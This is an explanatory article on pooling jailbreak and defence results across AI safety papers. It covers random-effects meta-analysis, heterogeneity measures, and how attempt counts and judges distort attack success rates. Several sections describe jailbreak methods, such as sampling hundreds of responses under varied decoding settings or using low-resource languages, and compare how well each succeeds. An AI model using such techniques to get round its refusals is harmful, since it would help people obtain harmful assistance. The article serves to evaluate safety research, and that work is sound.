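# Pooling Results Across AI Safety Papers When Studies Cluster by Research Group

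## What does it mean to pool results across AI safety papers?

Meta-analysis is a family of statistical methods that combine, or pool, the results of separate studies into one estimate. *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024) traces an early case to 1904, when Karl Pearson combined correlations from several studies of typhoid inoculation. Gene Glass coined the term "meta-analysis" in 1976. Researchers in medicine and psychology adopted the methods, and economists now use them to summarise research on, for example, labour market policies.

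AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, produces many numbers that seem suitable for pooling, most clearly in studies of jailbreaks. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a change to the request, or to the settings under which the model runs, meant to make the model comply anyway. To measure one, researchers apply it to each of a list of harmful requests (the prompts) and collect the responses.

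A judge then scores each response 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The judge, a term used by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, may be a group of people, a rule that searches for set phrases, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these scores, so 40 successes in 100 attempts give an ASR of 40%.

A defence is anything developers add to resist attack, such as a filter on incoming prompts or further training. Its robustness gain is the improvement over the same model without it, which can be expressed as a difference or as a proportion. Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 60% to 40% in one paper and from 15% to 10% in another. The differences are 20 points and 5 points, so the papers seem to disagree. As a proportion of the undefended rate, which is how Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026)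 define a defence's success in *SoK*, both gains are one third. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, advises against pooling differences unless there is a clear reason to expect them to be consistent, because relative measures tend to vary less between studies. Its evidence is medical, so for jailbreak defences it is mainly a reason to try both scales.

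### Why anyone would want one number

The literature on attacks, defences and test sets for language models is large. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 272 papers for *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), and last updated their search in May 2026. The literature also relies heavily on one measure, attack success rate (ASR). Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues compared, 20 assessed attacks by ASR alone.

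Yet a single paper often leaves much uncertain. If a paper reports an ASR of 40% on 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 30% to 50%. Someone deciding whether a defence is worth its drawbacks may care about a difference of five points, which a test of that size can't detect. Deeks and colleagues list greater precision first among the benefits of meta-analysis. They add that meta-analysis can answer questions no single study addressed, such as whether a defence tested on one model in each paper works across models, and can help settle conflicts between studies.

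Even without a formal method, a reader who skims ten papers and concludes that a defence "mostly works" has pooled their results, but nobody can inspect how much weight each paper received.

Pooling does not by itself make a number trustworthy. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak has an attack success rate (ASR) of 65%, compared with 40% for an older one. Those results describe one set of runs, but the claim that the new jailbreak is better also covers prompts nobody tried. A pooled estimate generalizes in the same way from a broader set of runs, and it is useless if the papers' ASRs measure different things, which they may well do.

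### Effect sizes, standard errors and weights

The effect size is the number a meta-analyst takes from each study to pool. Economists often use a partial correlation because their studies measure things in different units. For safety papers, the natural candidates are the attack success rate (ASR) and the robustness gain.

Each effect size needs a standard error, which describes how far the estimate would typically stray from its target if the researchers ran the study again on a fresh sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplies the reasoning for language models: treat the test questions as a random draw from a vast, unseen population of possible questions. For a success rate p on n independent prompts, the standard error is then

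√(p(1 − p)/n).

An attack success rate of 40% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. On 400 prompts, the standard error is 2.4 points, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

A robustness gain is a difference between two rates, and both contribute error. With 100 separate prompts on each side, a fall from 60% to 40% has a standard error of √(4.9² + 4.9²), or 6.9 points. But the defended and undefended models are usually tested on the same prompts, and a prompt that is easy to exploit in one tends to be easy in the other. Miller's formula for paired comparisons subtracts this shared variation, so if the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error drops to 4.9 points. A meta-analyst who has only the two published percentages has to guess the correlation.

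Pooling is then a weighted average. Study i usually gets the weight w_i = 1/SE_i², the inverse of its variance, where SE_i is its standard error, so more precise studies count for more. The pooled estimate is Σw_i y_i / Σw_i, where y_i is the effect size from study i, and its standard error is 1/√Σw_i. Deeks and colleagues note that these weights minimise the uncertainty of the pooled estimate.

Inverse-variance weighting works only if the standard errors are right, and in this field they are often wrong, when papers report them at all. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, says that most of the evaluation literature gives scores without error bars. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Because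 the weight is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, a paper with standard errors understated by that much would get roughly three to six times the weight it should, relative to a paper with correct ones.

### One true effect, or many

The simplest model of how results arise is the common-effect model:

y_i = μ + e_i

Here μ is a single true effect that every paper estimates, and e_i is the sampling error of paper i. With enough prompts, all the papers' estimates would converge on μ. Many texts call this the fixed-effect model. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews, distinguishes it from the plural "fixed-effects" model, which assumes that the true effects differ and are unrelated.

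The random-effects model adds a term:

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i

Now each paper has its own true effect, and u_i is that effect's difference from the average, μ. The true effect here is the value paper i would report with unlimited prompts and the same procedure, including its target model, version of the attack and judge. The variance of the u_i is τ² (tau squared), and the weights become 1/(SE_i² + τ²).

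Three invented papers on the same jailbreak show what the extra term does. The last column sets τ to 10 percentage points, about the value implied by the scatter of these three results. Estimating τ is a separate topic.

| Paper | Prompts | ASR | Standard error (points) | Share of weight, common-effect | Share of weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 4.9 | 17% | 32% |
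| B | 400 | 40% | 2.4 | 67% | 37% |
| C | 100 | 50% | 5.0 | 16% | 31% |
| Pooled | | | | 45.0% (standard error 2.0) | 49.5% (standard error 6.3) |

The common-effect model gives most of the weight to the largest paper, Paper B, because it has the most precise estimate of the one true rate. Paper B loses most of that advantage under random effects because it covers only one of the three settings, however precisely. The pooled standard error also triples.

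The common-effect model estimates a single success rate, taken to be the same in all three papers. The random-effects model estimates the average success rate across settings like these, including untested ones. Its standard error measures only how precisely the data locate that average, so the interval around the mean can be narrow even when the papers disagree widely.

The guides differ on how to choose between fixed-effect and random-effects models. Haghnejad and Farahati describe the common practice of testing for disagreement between studies and switching to random effects if the test finds some. Deeks and colleagues reject that practice outright, and report that many prefer to ask whether identical true effects are plausible. For jailbreaks, a single true rate is hard to believe, because Hong and colleagues treat every ASR as the product of a particular model, attack, defence, prompt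 sample and judge, and papers rarely match on all five. Random effects are therefore the sensible starting point.

### What independence requires

The formula 1/√Σw_i holds only under an assumption that is easy to pass over. For every pair of different papers i and j,

Cov(e_i, e_j) = 0 and Cov(u_i, u_j) = 0.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to deviate from their means in the same direction. The standard error of a pooled estimate requires only zero covariance between the sampling errors of different papers, and between their study effects, u_i. The random-effects model also assumes that study effects are uncorrelated with sampling errors. The common-effect model has no study effects, so only the condition on sampling errors applies. These conditions are weaker than full statistical independence.

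The variance of a weighted average shows why. It includes a term for each paper's own variance and, for every pair of papers, a term 2a_i a_j Cov(y_i, y_j), where a_i is the share of the weight that paper i receives. The covariance of two results is the covariance of their study effects plus the covariance of their sampling errors, and the standard formula sets both to zero. *A general framework for meta-analyzing dependent studies with overlapping subjects* (2013), written for genetics, gives an example with two studies that each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, their average has a variance of 0.5. If their correlation is 0.99, the variance is 0.995, so the second study adds almost no precision. An analyst using the standard formula would report 0.5 in both cases.

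Sampling errors are correlated when two papers test the same prompts. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, say that sampling errors are generally uncorrelated when each estimate comes from a distinct study "with no overlapping participants". In a jailbreak test, the prompts are the equivalent of participants. If a public list happens to contain an unusually high share of prompts that models often fail to refuse, every paper using it will overstate the ASR for prompts in general. Miller expects scores on the same questions to be positively correlated even across unrelated models.

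Miller's own figures allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. A third of the sampling variance then comes from which prompts are on the list, and two thirds from chance in the model's answers. Two papers that run the same attack on the same model with the same list share the part due to the list, so their sampling errors have a correlation of one third. If both papers average four answers per prompt, the correlation rises to two thirds. Careful measurement makes each paper more precise and the two papers more alike. (Someone who cares only about that particular list of prompts can ignore all this, because the choice of prompts is then no longer a source of error.)

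The study effects fail the condition when two papers from one group use the same in-house judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that one family of attacks had a mean ASR of 96.0% with a keyword rule as the judge and 2.7% with a language model. Few judges will differ that much, but suppose a group's judge is lenient enough to add ten points to the ASR of whatever the group tests. Those ten points enter u_i in every paper the group writes, so the papers will agree with one another for a reason unrelated to the attack. Using different prompts in two such papers would make their sampling errors independent but would not remove the shared ten points.

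### Authors, references and test materials

Papers can be connected in several ways, and the connections don't all threaten the same part of the assumption.

Shared authors are a familiar source of dependence in other fields. *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates* (Hedges, 2010) lists studies from the same laboratory, investigator or team as a source of correlated true effects, and remarks that analysts in some areas seldom model this dependence. *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2021) describes a model for this situation, in which results from one group resemble each other because of the group's common features, even though each comes from a separate sample. A safety group's common features might include its code, its judge and how it usually sets up attacks. If the group also reuses its prompts, the sampling errors become correlated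 as well.

Shared references are weaker evidence of correlated results, because two papers can cite the same work in their introductions without it affecting what either one measures. A shared citation matters when both papers also take something from the cited work that affects their measurements. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that new jailbreak papers often compare themselves with earlier attacks in a single configuration, although the attack success rate varies a good deal with the settings. If several papers copy one configuration from the work they cite, they also copy whatever is unusual about it.

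Shared test materials (prompts, target models and judges) can produce either kind of correlation even when papers have no authors in common. In cancer research, for example, investigators have filled gaps in one dataset with measurements from another, as Abbas-Aghababazadeh, Xu and Haibe-Kains (2023) describe in *The impact of violating the independence assumption in meta-analysis on biomarker discovery*. In their simulations, the confidence intervals of an ordinary meta-analysis contained the true value less often as it included more of these dependent results. Sharing is even easier in AI safety, since two groups that have never been in contact can download the same prompts and run the same public judge on the same model.

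## How do economists measure disagreement between studies?

A random-effects meta-analysis requires a value for τ², the variance of the true effects, but the results that papers report also vary because of sampling error. Economists, like other meta-analysts, use a test statistic called Q to separate the two sources of variation, then describe the disagreement with τ², I² and the prediction interval.

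An invented data set shows how. Twelve papers test the same defence and report its robustness gain as a cut in attack success rate (ASR), in percentage points:

38, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 5, 15, 20, 25, 25, 30

Each result has a standard error of 5 points, about what you would get from testing 100 prompts both with and without the defence. Because the standard errors are equal, every paper gets the same weight and the pooled estimate is the plain average, 31.5 points.

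### Testing for excess scatter

Cochran's Q adds up how far the papers lie from the pooled estimate:

Q = Σw_i(y_i − μ̂)²

Here w_i is 1/SE_i² and μ̂ is the common-effect estimate. Each term is the squared distance between a paper's result and μ̂, measured in that paper's standard errors. The paper with a cut of 5 points is 26.5 points below μ̂, or 5.3 standard errors, and adds 28.1 to Q. The paper with a cut of 30 points adds 0.1. Across all the papers, Q is 82.3.

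If all twelve papers had the same true effect, Q would average 11, its degrees of freedom (k − 1 for k papers), and would exceed 19.7 only one time in twenty. Since Q is 82.3, the true effects almost certainly differ, provided the standard errors are right.

The test is less helpful in closer cases. Haghnejad and Farahati note that it often misses heterogeneity when studies are few or small, and that with many large studies it has "excessive power", so even trivial differences test as significant. A single true effect is implausible for jailbreaks anyway, so the size of the differences matters more than whether they exist.

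### Estimating τ²

The most widely used estimator, which DerSimonian and Laird proposed in 1986, works backwards from Q. If the true effects have variance τ², then Q averages

(k − 1) + τ²C, where C = Σw_i − Σw_i²/Σw_i.

Setting this average equal to the observed Q and solving for τ² gives

τ̂² = (Q − (k − 1))/C.

Analysts replace a negative answer with zero. In the example, every w_i is 1/25, or 0.04, so C is 0.48 − 0.04 = 0.44 and τ² is 71.3/0.44 = 162.

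Equal standard errors allow a simple check. The ordinary sample variance of the twelve results is 187. Sampling error accounts for 5² = 25 of that, which leaves 162 for differences between true effects. The square root of 162 is 12.7 points, which is τ, the estimated standard deviation of the defence's true effect across papers.

The main alternative is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). It assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, and looks for the τ² that makes the observed scatter most probable, allowing for the fact that the mean comes from the same data. *Evaluation of statistical methods used to meta‐analyse results from interrupted time series* gives the estimator as

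τ̂² = Σw_i*²[(y_i − μ̂)² − SE_i²]/Σw_i*² + 1/Σw_i*,

where w_i* is the random-effects weight, 1/(SE_i² + τ̂²), and μ̂ now uses those weights. Since τ̂² appears on both sides, the software starts with a guess, computes the right-hand side and feeds the answer back in. Starting from zero, the twelve papers give 148.5, then 160.9, then 161.9, and the value settles at 162.

The two methods agree here only because the standard errors are equal. The standard errors were unequal for the three invented jailbreak papers with ASRs of 60%, 40% and 50%, and there DerSimonian–Laird gives a τ² of 102 and REML gives 89. That difference hardly matters (τ is 10.1 or 9.4 points), but the choice of method can matter more elsewhere. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* (2015) lists 16 estimators. It describes DerSimonian–Laird as a default that statisticians have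 long challenged. Based on simulations, it favors REML for continuous outcomes and Paule–Mandel for both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes.

A dozen papers are too few to estimate τ² precisely, whichever estimator the analyst picks. To get a confidence interval, the same review recommends the Q-profile method, in which the analyst recomputes Q with the random-effects weights for each candidate τ² and keeps the candidates for which Q falls within the range expected by chance. For the twelve papers, the 95% interval for τ² runs from 69 to 514, so τ could be anywhere from about 8 to 23 points.

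### The mean and its confidence interval

Adding τ² brings each paper's total variance to 187, so the standard error of the mean is √(187/12), or 3.9 points. Under the common-effect model, it would be 1.4 points.

The textbook 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, runs from 23.8 to 39.2. Haghnejad and Farahati report that such intervals are often too narrow, particularly with few studies, because they treat the estimate of τ² as exact. A common remedy is to take the multiplier from a t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. With 11 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.20, and the wider interval runs from 22.8 to 40.2.

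Economists also use the Hartung–Knapp method, which rescales the standard error according to how widely the results scatter around the random-effects mean. In this example the scaling factor is exactly 1, so the interval stays the same. The method generally gives wider intervals than the textbook formula, but it can give narrower ones when the results agree closely.

All these intervals concern the average effect, and all of them treat the twelve papers as independent.

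### The prediction interval

Suppose a thirteenth team tests the defence in a new setting. The average is the natural guess for what it will find, but the true effect in that setting could be well above or below it. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a range for that new true effect:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

The multiplier t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. Here t is 2.23, the square root is 13.3, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 1.8 to 61.2 points. On this evidence, the defence might cut the ASR in a new setting by anywhere from almost nothing to 60 points.

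More papers would not narrow this range much. With 1,200 papers instead of twelve, and the same τ² and mean, the confidence interval for the mean would shrink to between 30.7 and 32.3. The prediction interval would still run from about 6.5 to 56.5, because averaging reduces the uncertainty about the mean but not the variation between settings.

The interval is for the thirteenth team's true effect. The team's published figure will also contain sampling error, and with a standard error of 5 points, the range for that figure is −0.2 to 63.2. A published result of zero would therefore not be very surprising, even if the defence helps a little everywhere.

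The new setting also has to be comparable with the old ones. Higgins and colleagues call this condition exchangeability, which means that before seeing any results, the analyst expects the true effects to differ but has no reason to expect any particular one to be larger. An analyst who knows that the new team uses an unusually strict judge has a reason to expect its effect to differ in a particular direction, and shouldn't rely on the interval.

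Even when that condition holds, a given 95% prediction interval may not cover 95% of the true effects. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom an ad hoc allowance for not knowing τ². Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated the available methods and measured how much of the true distribution each interval covered. The 95% is an average over repeated meta-analyses. When there are few studies, most intervals cover nearly all the true effects but some cover far fewer, and an analyst with one data set can't tell which kind they have. Earlier simulations, reviewed by Haghnejad and Farahati, found that the formula performs reasonably well with at least five studies and enough heterogeneity. The twelve papers meet both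 conditions, so 1.8 to 61.2 is a fair rough guide, though the exact endpoints are not very reliable.

### What the mean conveys when τ² is large

Higgins and colleagues illustrate the problem with two data sets. One contains eight real trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, with an estimated τ² of zero. The other contains 80 imaginary studies whose results vary widely. Both have the same mean and standard error, because Higgins and colleagues chose the numbers so that the precision gained from the extra studies equals the precision lost to heterogeneity. A doctor who saw only the mean and standard error could not tell the data sets apart, even though the treatment's effect depends heavily on circumstances in the second and shows no sign of varying in the first.

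The 31.5 points in the jailbreak example is still the best single estimate of the average cut across settings like these twelve, and someone who plans to use the defence in many such settings could reasonably plan around it, unless selective reporting has inflated the pooled mean. But for a developer with one model to protect, there is almost a one in five chance that the true cut is below 20 points, taking the estimates at face value and assuming a normal distribution. If the defence is worth using only when the cut exceeds 20 points, the developer needs to know that chance, which can't be calculated from the mean and its standard error alone.

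That calculation assumes that true effects are normally distributed, and there is usually little reason to believe this. Sampling errors are roughly normal because each result averages over many prompts, but no similar process makes true effects normal. For example, a defence might work well against most attacks and fail completely against one family of them, so the true effects would form two clumps.

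*Meta-Analysis Without Normality* (Sui and Tipton, 2026) compares three distributions of true effects, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A standard meta-analysis would report the same mean and τ² for all three, but the share of true effects below zero, meaning that the intervention does harm, depends on the distribution's shape. That share is 16% under a normal distribution, 10% under a skewed (log-normal) one, and 27% under a mixture with two clumps.

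This method estimates the shape of the distribution of true effects from the data. It places 20 or 30 narrow normal curves at fixed, evenly spaced positions and estimates a weight for each, so that the weighted sum can take almost any form. To keep the model from fitting every bump in the data, it penalizes weights that change abruptly from one curve to the next. When the penalty is very strong, the result is an ordinary normal distribution. In the paper's simulations, the method estimated tail probabilities, such as the chance of harm, much more accurately than the standard model when the true effects were not normal, and was only slightly less accurate when they were.

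That advantage appeared in large, highly heterogeneous meta-analyses, and twelve papers are too few for it. The example shows a hint of an odd shape, since only one paper falls within six points of the mean, where a normal distribution with the same spread would put about four. But chance can easily produce a gap like that. The mean and τ² can be estimated more reliably than the shape. Sui and Tipton cite earlier simulations in which estimates of the mean performed well even when the true effects were far from normal, and they note that the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ² doesn't assume normality. REML and the usual prediction interval do assume it.

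### Why I² doesn't measure how far effects differ

Readers of meta-analyses see I² more often than τ². It is the estimated share of the variation between results that comes from heterogeneity:

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q

Again, analysts set negative values to zero. For the twelve papers, I² is 71.3/82.3, or 87%. Dividing τ² by the total variance, 162/187, gives the same figure. The difficulty is that the total includes sampling variance, so I² depends on how many prompts the papers used as well as on how much the defence's effect varies.

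The table keeps the mean at 31.5 and τ² at 162 and changes only the number of prompts.

| Prompts per paper (approximate) | Standard error (points) | τ (points) | I² | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 12.7 | 62% | 1.3 to 61.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.7 | 87% | 1.8 to 61.2 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 12.7 | 96% | 1.9 to 61.1 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 12.7 | 99% | 2.0 to 61.0 |

The defence is equally unpredictable in every row, yet I² rises from 62% to 99%. I² can also be high when effects barely differ. If each paper used 2,500 prompts, giving a standard error of 1 point, and τ were only 2.5 points, I² would be 86%. Nearly all the true cuts would then lie within 5 points of the mean, a difference few developers would care about.

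In *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed that I² can rise as studies get larger, even when the underlying heterogeneity stays the same. They took 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, held the underlying mean and heterogeneity fixed, and simulated the results the trials might have had with more patients. I² was 19% in the original trials, 29% with 4 times as many patients, 85% with 16 times as many, and 96% with 64 times as many. The estimates of τ² varied by chance but did not rise on average. Rücker and colleagues conclude that anyone deciding whether to pool should look at τ² and ask whether differences of that size matter in practice. A safety researcher could set a threshold in advance, for example by deciding that a τ above 10 points makes a single pooled figure too vague to act on.

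Their advice matters more for jailbreak tests than for drug trials, because testing another prompt costs much less than enrolling another patient. As papers test more prompts, I² will rise towards 100% even if defences remain just as consistent.

Verbal labels for I² add to the confusion. In the medical handbook's rough guide, an I² of 50% to 90% may be "substantial" and one of 75% to 100% is "considerable", so the 87% in the example fits both labels. According to *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta‐Analysis*, the statisticians who developed I² never intended such thresholds as rules for deciding whether to pool. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* proposes dropping the labels altogether, because an I² of 90% can occur when all the effects are large and beneficial or when they range from benefit to harm.

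I² is also an unreliable estimate of the share it describes in small meta-analyses. *Estimates of heterogeneity (I2) can be biased in small meta-analyses* (2014) calculates that with seven studies and no heterogeneity, I² averages about 12%, because chance can push it above zero but never below. In reviews from the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical meta-analyses, the 95% confidence interval for I² typically runs from 0 to 60%. The interval for the twelve invented papers is narrower, from 73% to 95%, because their disagreement is so large.

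I² is still useful for rough comparisons between literatures that measure different things, because it has no units. It also shows whether sampling error alone could account for most of the scatter.

### How much disagreement economists find

The invented I² of 87% is ordinary by the standards of economics. *The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2017) surveyed 159 areas of empirical economics, with about 64,000 estimates from more than 6,700 studies. The median I² in that survey was 93%, according to *Practical Significance, Meta-Analysis and the Credibility of Economics* (Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2019).

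A broader survey gives a similar figure. In *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) examined 100 meta-analyses from each discipline, most of them from around November 2021. They found a median I² of 89% in business and economics, compared with 67% in pharmacy and 80% overall. However, only 30 of the 100 economics papers reported I², and only 13 reported τ or τ². The gap between economics and pharmacy is hard to interpret without τ², since economists may simply have more precise estimates.

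Examples in natural units are easier to judge. Stanley and Doucouliagos describe research on the minimum wage, where the usual effect size is an elasticity, the percentage change in employment when the minimum wage rises by 1%. Reported elasticities run from −19 to nearly +5, with an average of −0.19 and a standard deviation of 1.1, almost six times as large. Regulators use estimates of the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. In one meta-analysis, these estimates run from under half a million dollars to $53.6 million, with an average of $9.5 million and a standard deviation of $10.3 million. Both standard deviations include sampling error, so they overstate τ. Even so, a policymaker who took either average as the likely result of a particular policy could be badly wrong.

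Economists expect studies to disagree. A rise in the minimum wage may affect teenagers in a recession differently from adults in a boom, so some of the disagreement reflects real differences in the world. But Stanley and Doucouliagos also count errors of method as heterogeneity, including the bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a statistical model. A study's true effect depends on its procedure, so a biased procedure has a biased true effect. Similarly, in jailbreak papers, a τ of 12.7 points could mean that the defence protects some models much better than others, or that some papers used lenient judges, and τ² alone can't distinguish the two.

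### Explaining the differences with meta-regression

Economists therefore rarely stop at the average. They try to find out which features of the studies go with larger or smaller effects, using meta-regression. In its simplest form the model is

y_i = β₀ + β₁x_i + u_i + e_i.

The new term contains a moderator, x_i, a recorded feature of study i. For the jailbreak papers, x_i could be 1 if the judge was a keyword rule and 0 if it was a language model. Then β₀ is the average cut in papers with a language-model judge, and β₁ is how much larger the average cut is in papers with a keyword rule. The variance of u_i is now the residual heterogeneity, the part the moderator doesn't explain. If adding the type of judge as a moderator reduced τ² from 162 to 100, the type of judge would account for 38% of the heterogeneity.

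A simpler version leaves out u_i and assumes that the moderators explain every difference between true effects. Haghnejad and Farahati advise against it. Some heterogeneity nearly always remains, and ignoring it makes the standard errors too small, so irrelevant moderators look important too often.

Meta-regressions in economics typically include moderators such as the statistical method, the kind of data, the year, and whether the original study left out a variable that others included. Stanley and Doucouliagos say that these regressions usually explain much of the excess variation. Economists also have enough data to run them. Wu and colleagues found that the median meta-analysis in business and economics covers 53.5 studies and 163.5 estimates, compared with 11 studies and 13 estimates in pharmacy.

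Twelve jailbreak papers are closer to the pharmacy case. Even if the defence is the same, the target model, the attack, the prompts and the judge can all vary. A yes-or-no moderator for each would require estimating five coefficients, including the intercept, from twelve results, and with so many candidate features, some will seem to matter by chance. Features also tend to occur together. If the papers that used a keyword rule also tested older models, the regression can't separate the effect of the lenient judge from that of the weaker model, and adding more papers with the same combination wouldn't help. Higgins and colleagues say that choosing moderators is difficult in theory as well as in practice, and recommend random effects where there are no obvious candidates.

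## Can attack success rates from different papers be compared?

The calculations so far used every paper's attack success rate (ASR) as reported. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published ASRs can't support the comparisons researchers make with them, because the rates either measure different things or measure the same thing inaccurately.

An attack success rate (ASR) can be treated as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability has a definite value only once someone has specified what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker can do, including the number of attempts. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand.

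On this account, two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the two estimands would give evidence for the claim at issue, such as that one attack is better than another. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR accurately measure its own estimand. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled. A trial that used the same period for both treatments but kept unreliable records of deaths would fail the second.

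### One attempt or the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a single paper, which introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that changes the model's settings. The paper reported an ASR of 89% for this method against a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for GCG, an older automated attack. The researchers generated one response to each prompt for GCG but 392 for their own method, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. So 31% estimates the chance that one response succeeds, while 89% is close to the chance that at least one of 392 does.

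More attempts raise the ASR even if the attack gets no better. Suppose each attempt on a given prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each attempt has a probability of success of p = 0.01. The attack success rate is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 attempts, and about 98% with 400.

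A meta-analyst can't use this formula to convert every paper's ASR to the same number of attempts, because prompts differ in difficulty. If half the prompts have a p of 0.02 and the other half never succeed, the average for one attempt is still 1%, but the ASR at 90 attempts is 42%, not the 60% from the formula. The conversion depends on how p varies between prompts, which a meta-analyst can't work out from a single published percentage.

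Chouldechova and colleagues found the same pattern in two Llama 2 chat models. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 settings. With one response per prompt, the attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make the output more random). When a prompt counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose with temperature, because many more prompts had a small chance of success.

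An attack can also look better than no attack simply because it was given more attempts. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024) tested 17 attacks on eight models with 160 questions. It counted an attack as successful on a question if any of about 50 attempts worked, but for the baseline it asked each unmodified question only once. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline on one Llama 2 model, asking each unmodified question 50 times at a high temperature, and got an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the best attack beat the baseline, but much of the attacks' apparent effect could be due to repeated attempts.

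Nguyen and colleagues show that the number of responses an attack may use can change which attack looks stronger. They tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list. On Vicuna, the attack called rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception scored 32%, but rewriting could generate up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. With a limit of five responses per request for both, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%.

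The change also reduced the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues ran each test once and don't claim statistical significance. Even so, with 50 requests, both gaps exceed three standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain them.

Researchers also choose settings other than the number of attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports an attack family whose ASR on Mistral-7B was 81% in the best of 36 configurations and 15.9% on average. If one paper reports its best configuration and another reports a default, pooling them averages a maximum with a more typical value.

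### How judges and prompts distort the rate

Even if two papers allow the same number of attempts, their judges may count different responses as successes. Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to their eight attacks. The first was a keyword rule, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier that earlier researchers had trained on human preferences between responses. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored each response for refusal, specificity and how convincing it was. The table shows four of the attacks, with results combined across the three target models for a total of 150 cases per attack.

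| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource language attack ranked first of the eight attacks when the keyword rule or the classifier scored the responses, and last when the language model did. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so the keyword rule counts them as successes even though they give no harmful help.

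The classifier is far more lenient than the language model on the first attack and far stricter on the second, so an analyst can't correct for the difference by treating one judge as consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to determine which judge was right, and nobody has validated their language-model judge in this setting.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge error. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one response per prompt, the expected ASR is

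TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. On the first model, the judge labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured ASR is 46%. On the second, it labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured ASR is 60%. The measured ASRs differ by 14 points even though the models are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both.

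In one reported case, changing the judge reversed which model appeared more vulnerable to an attack. Under a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

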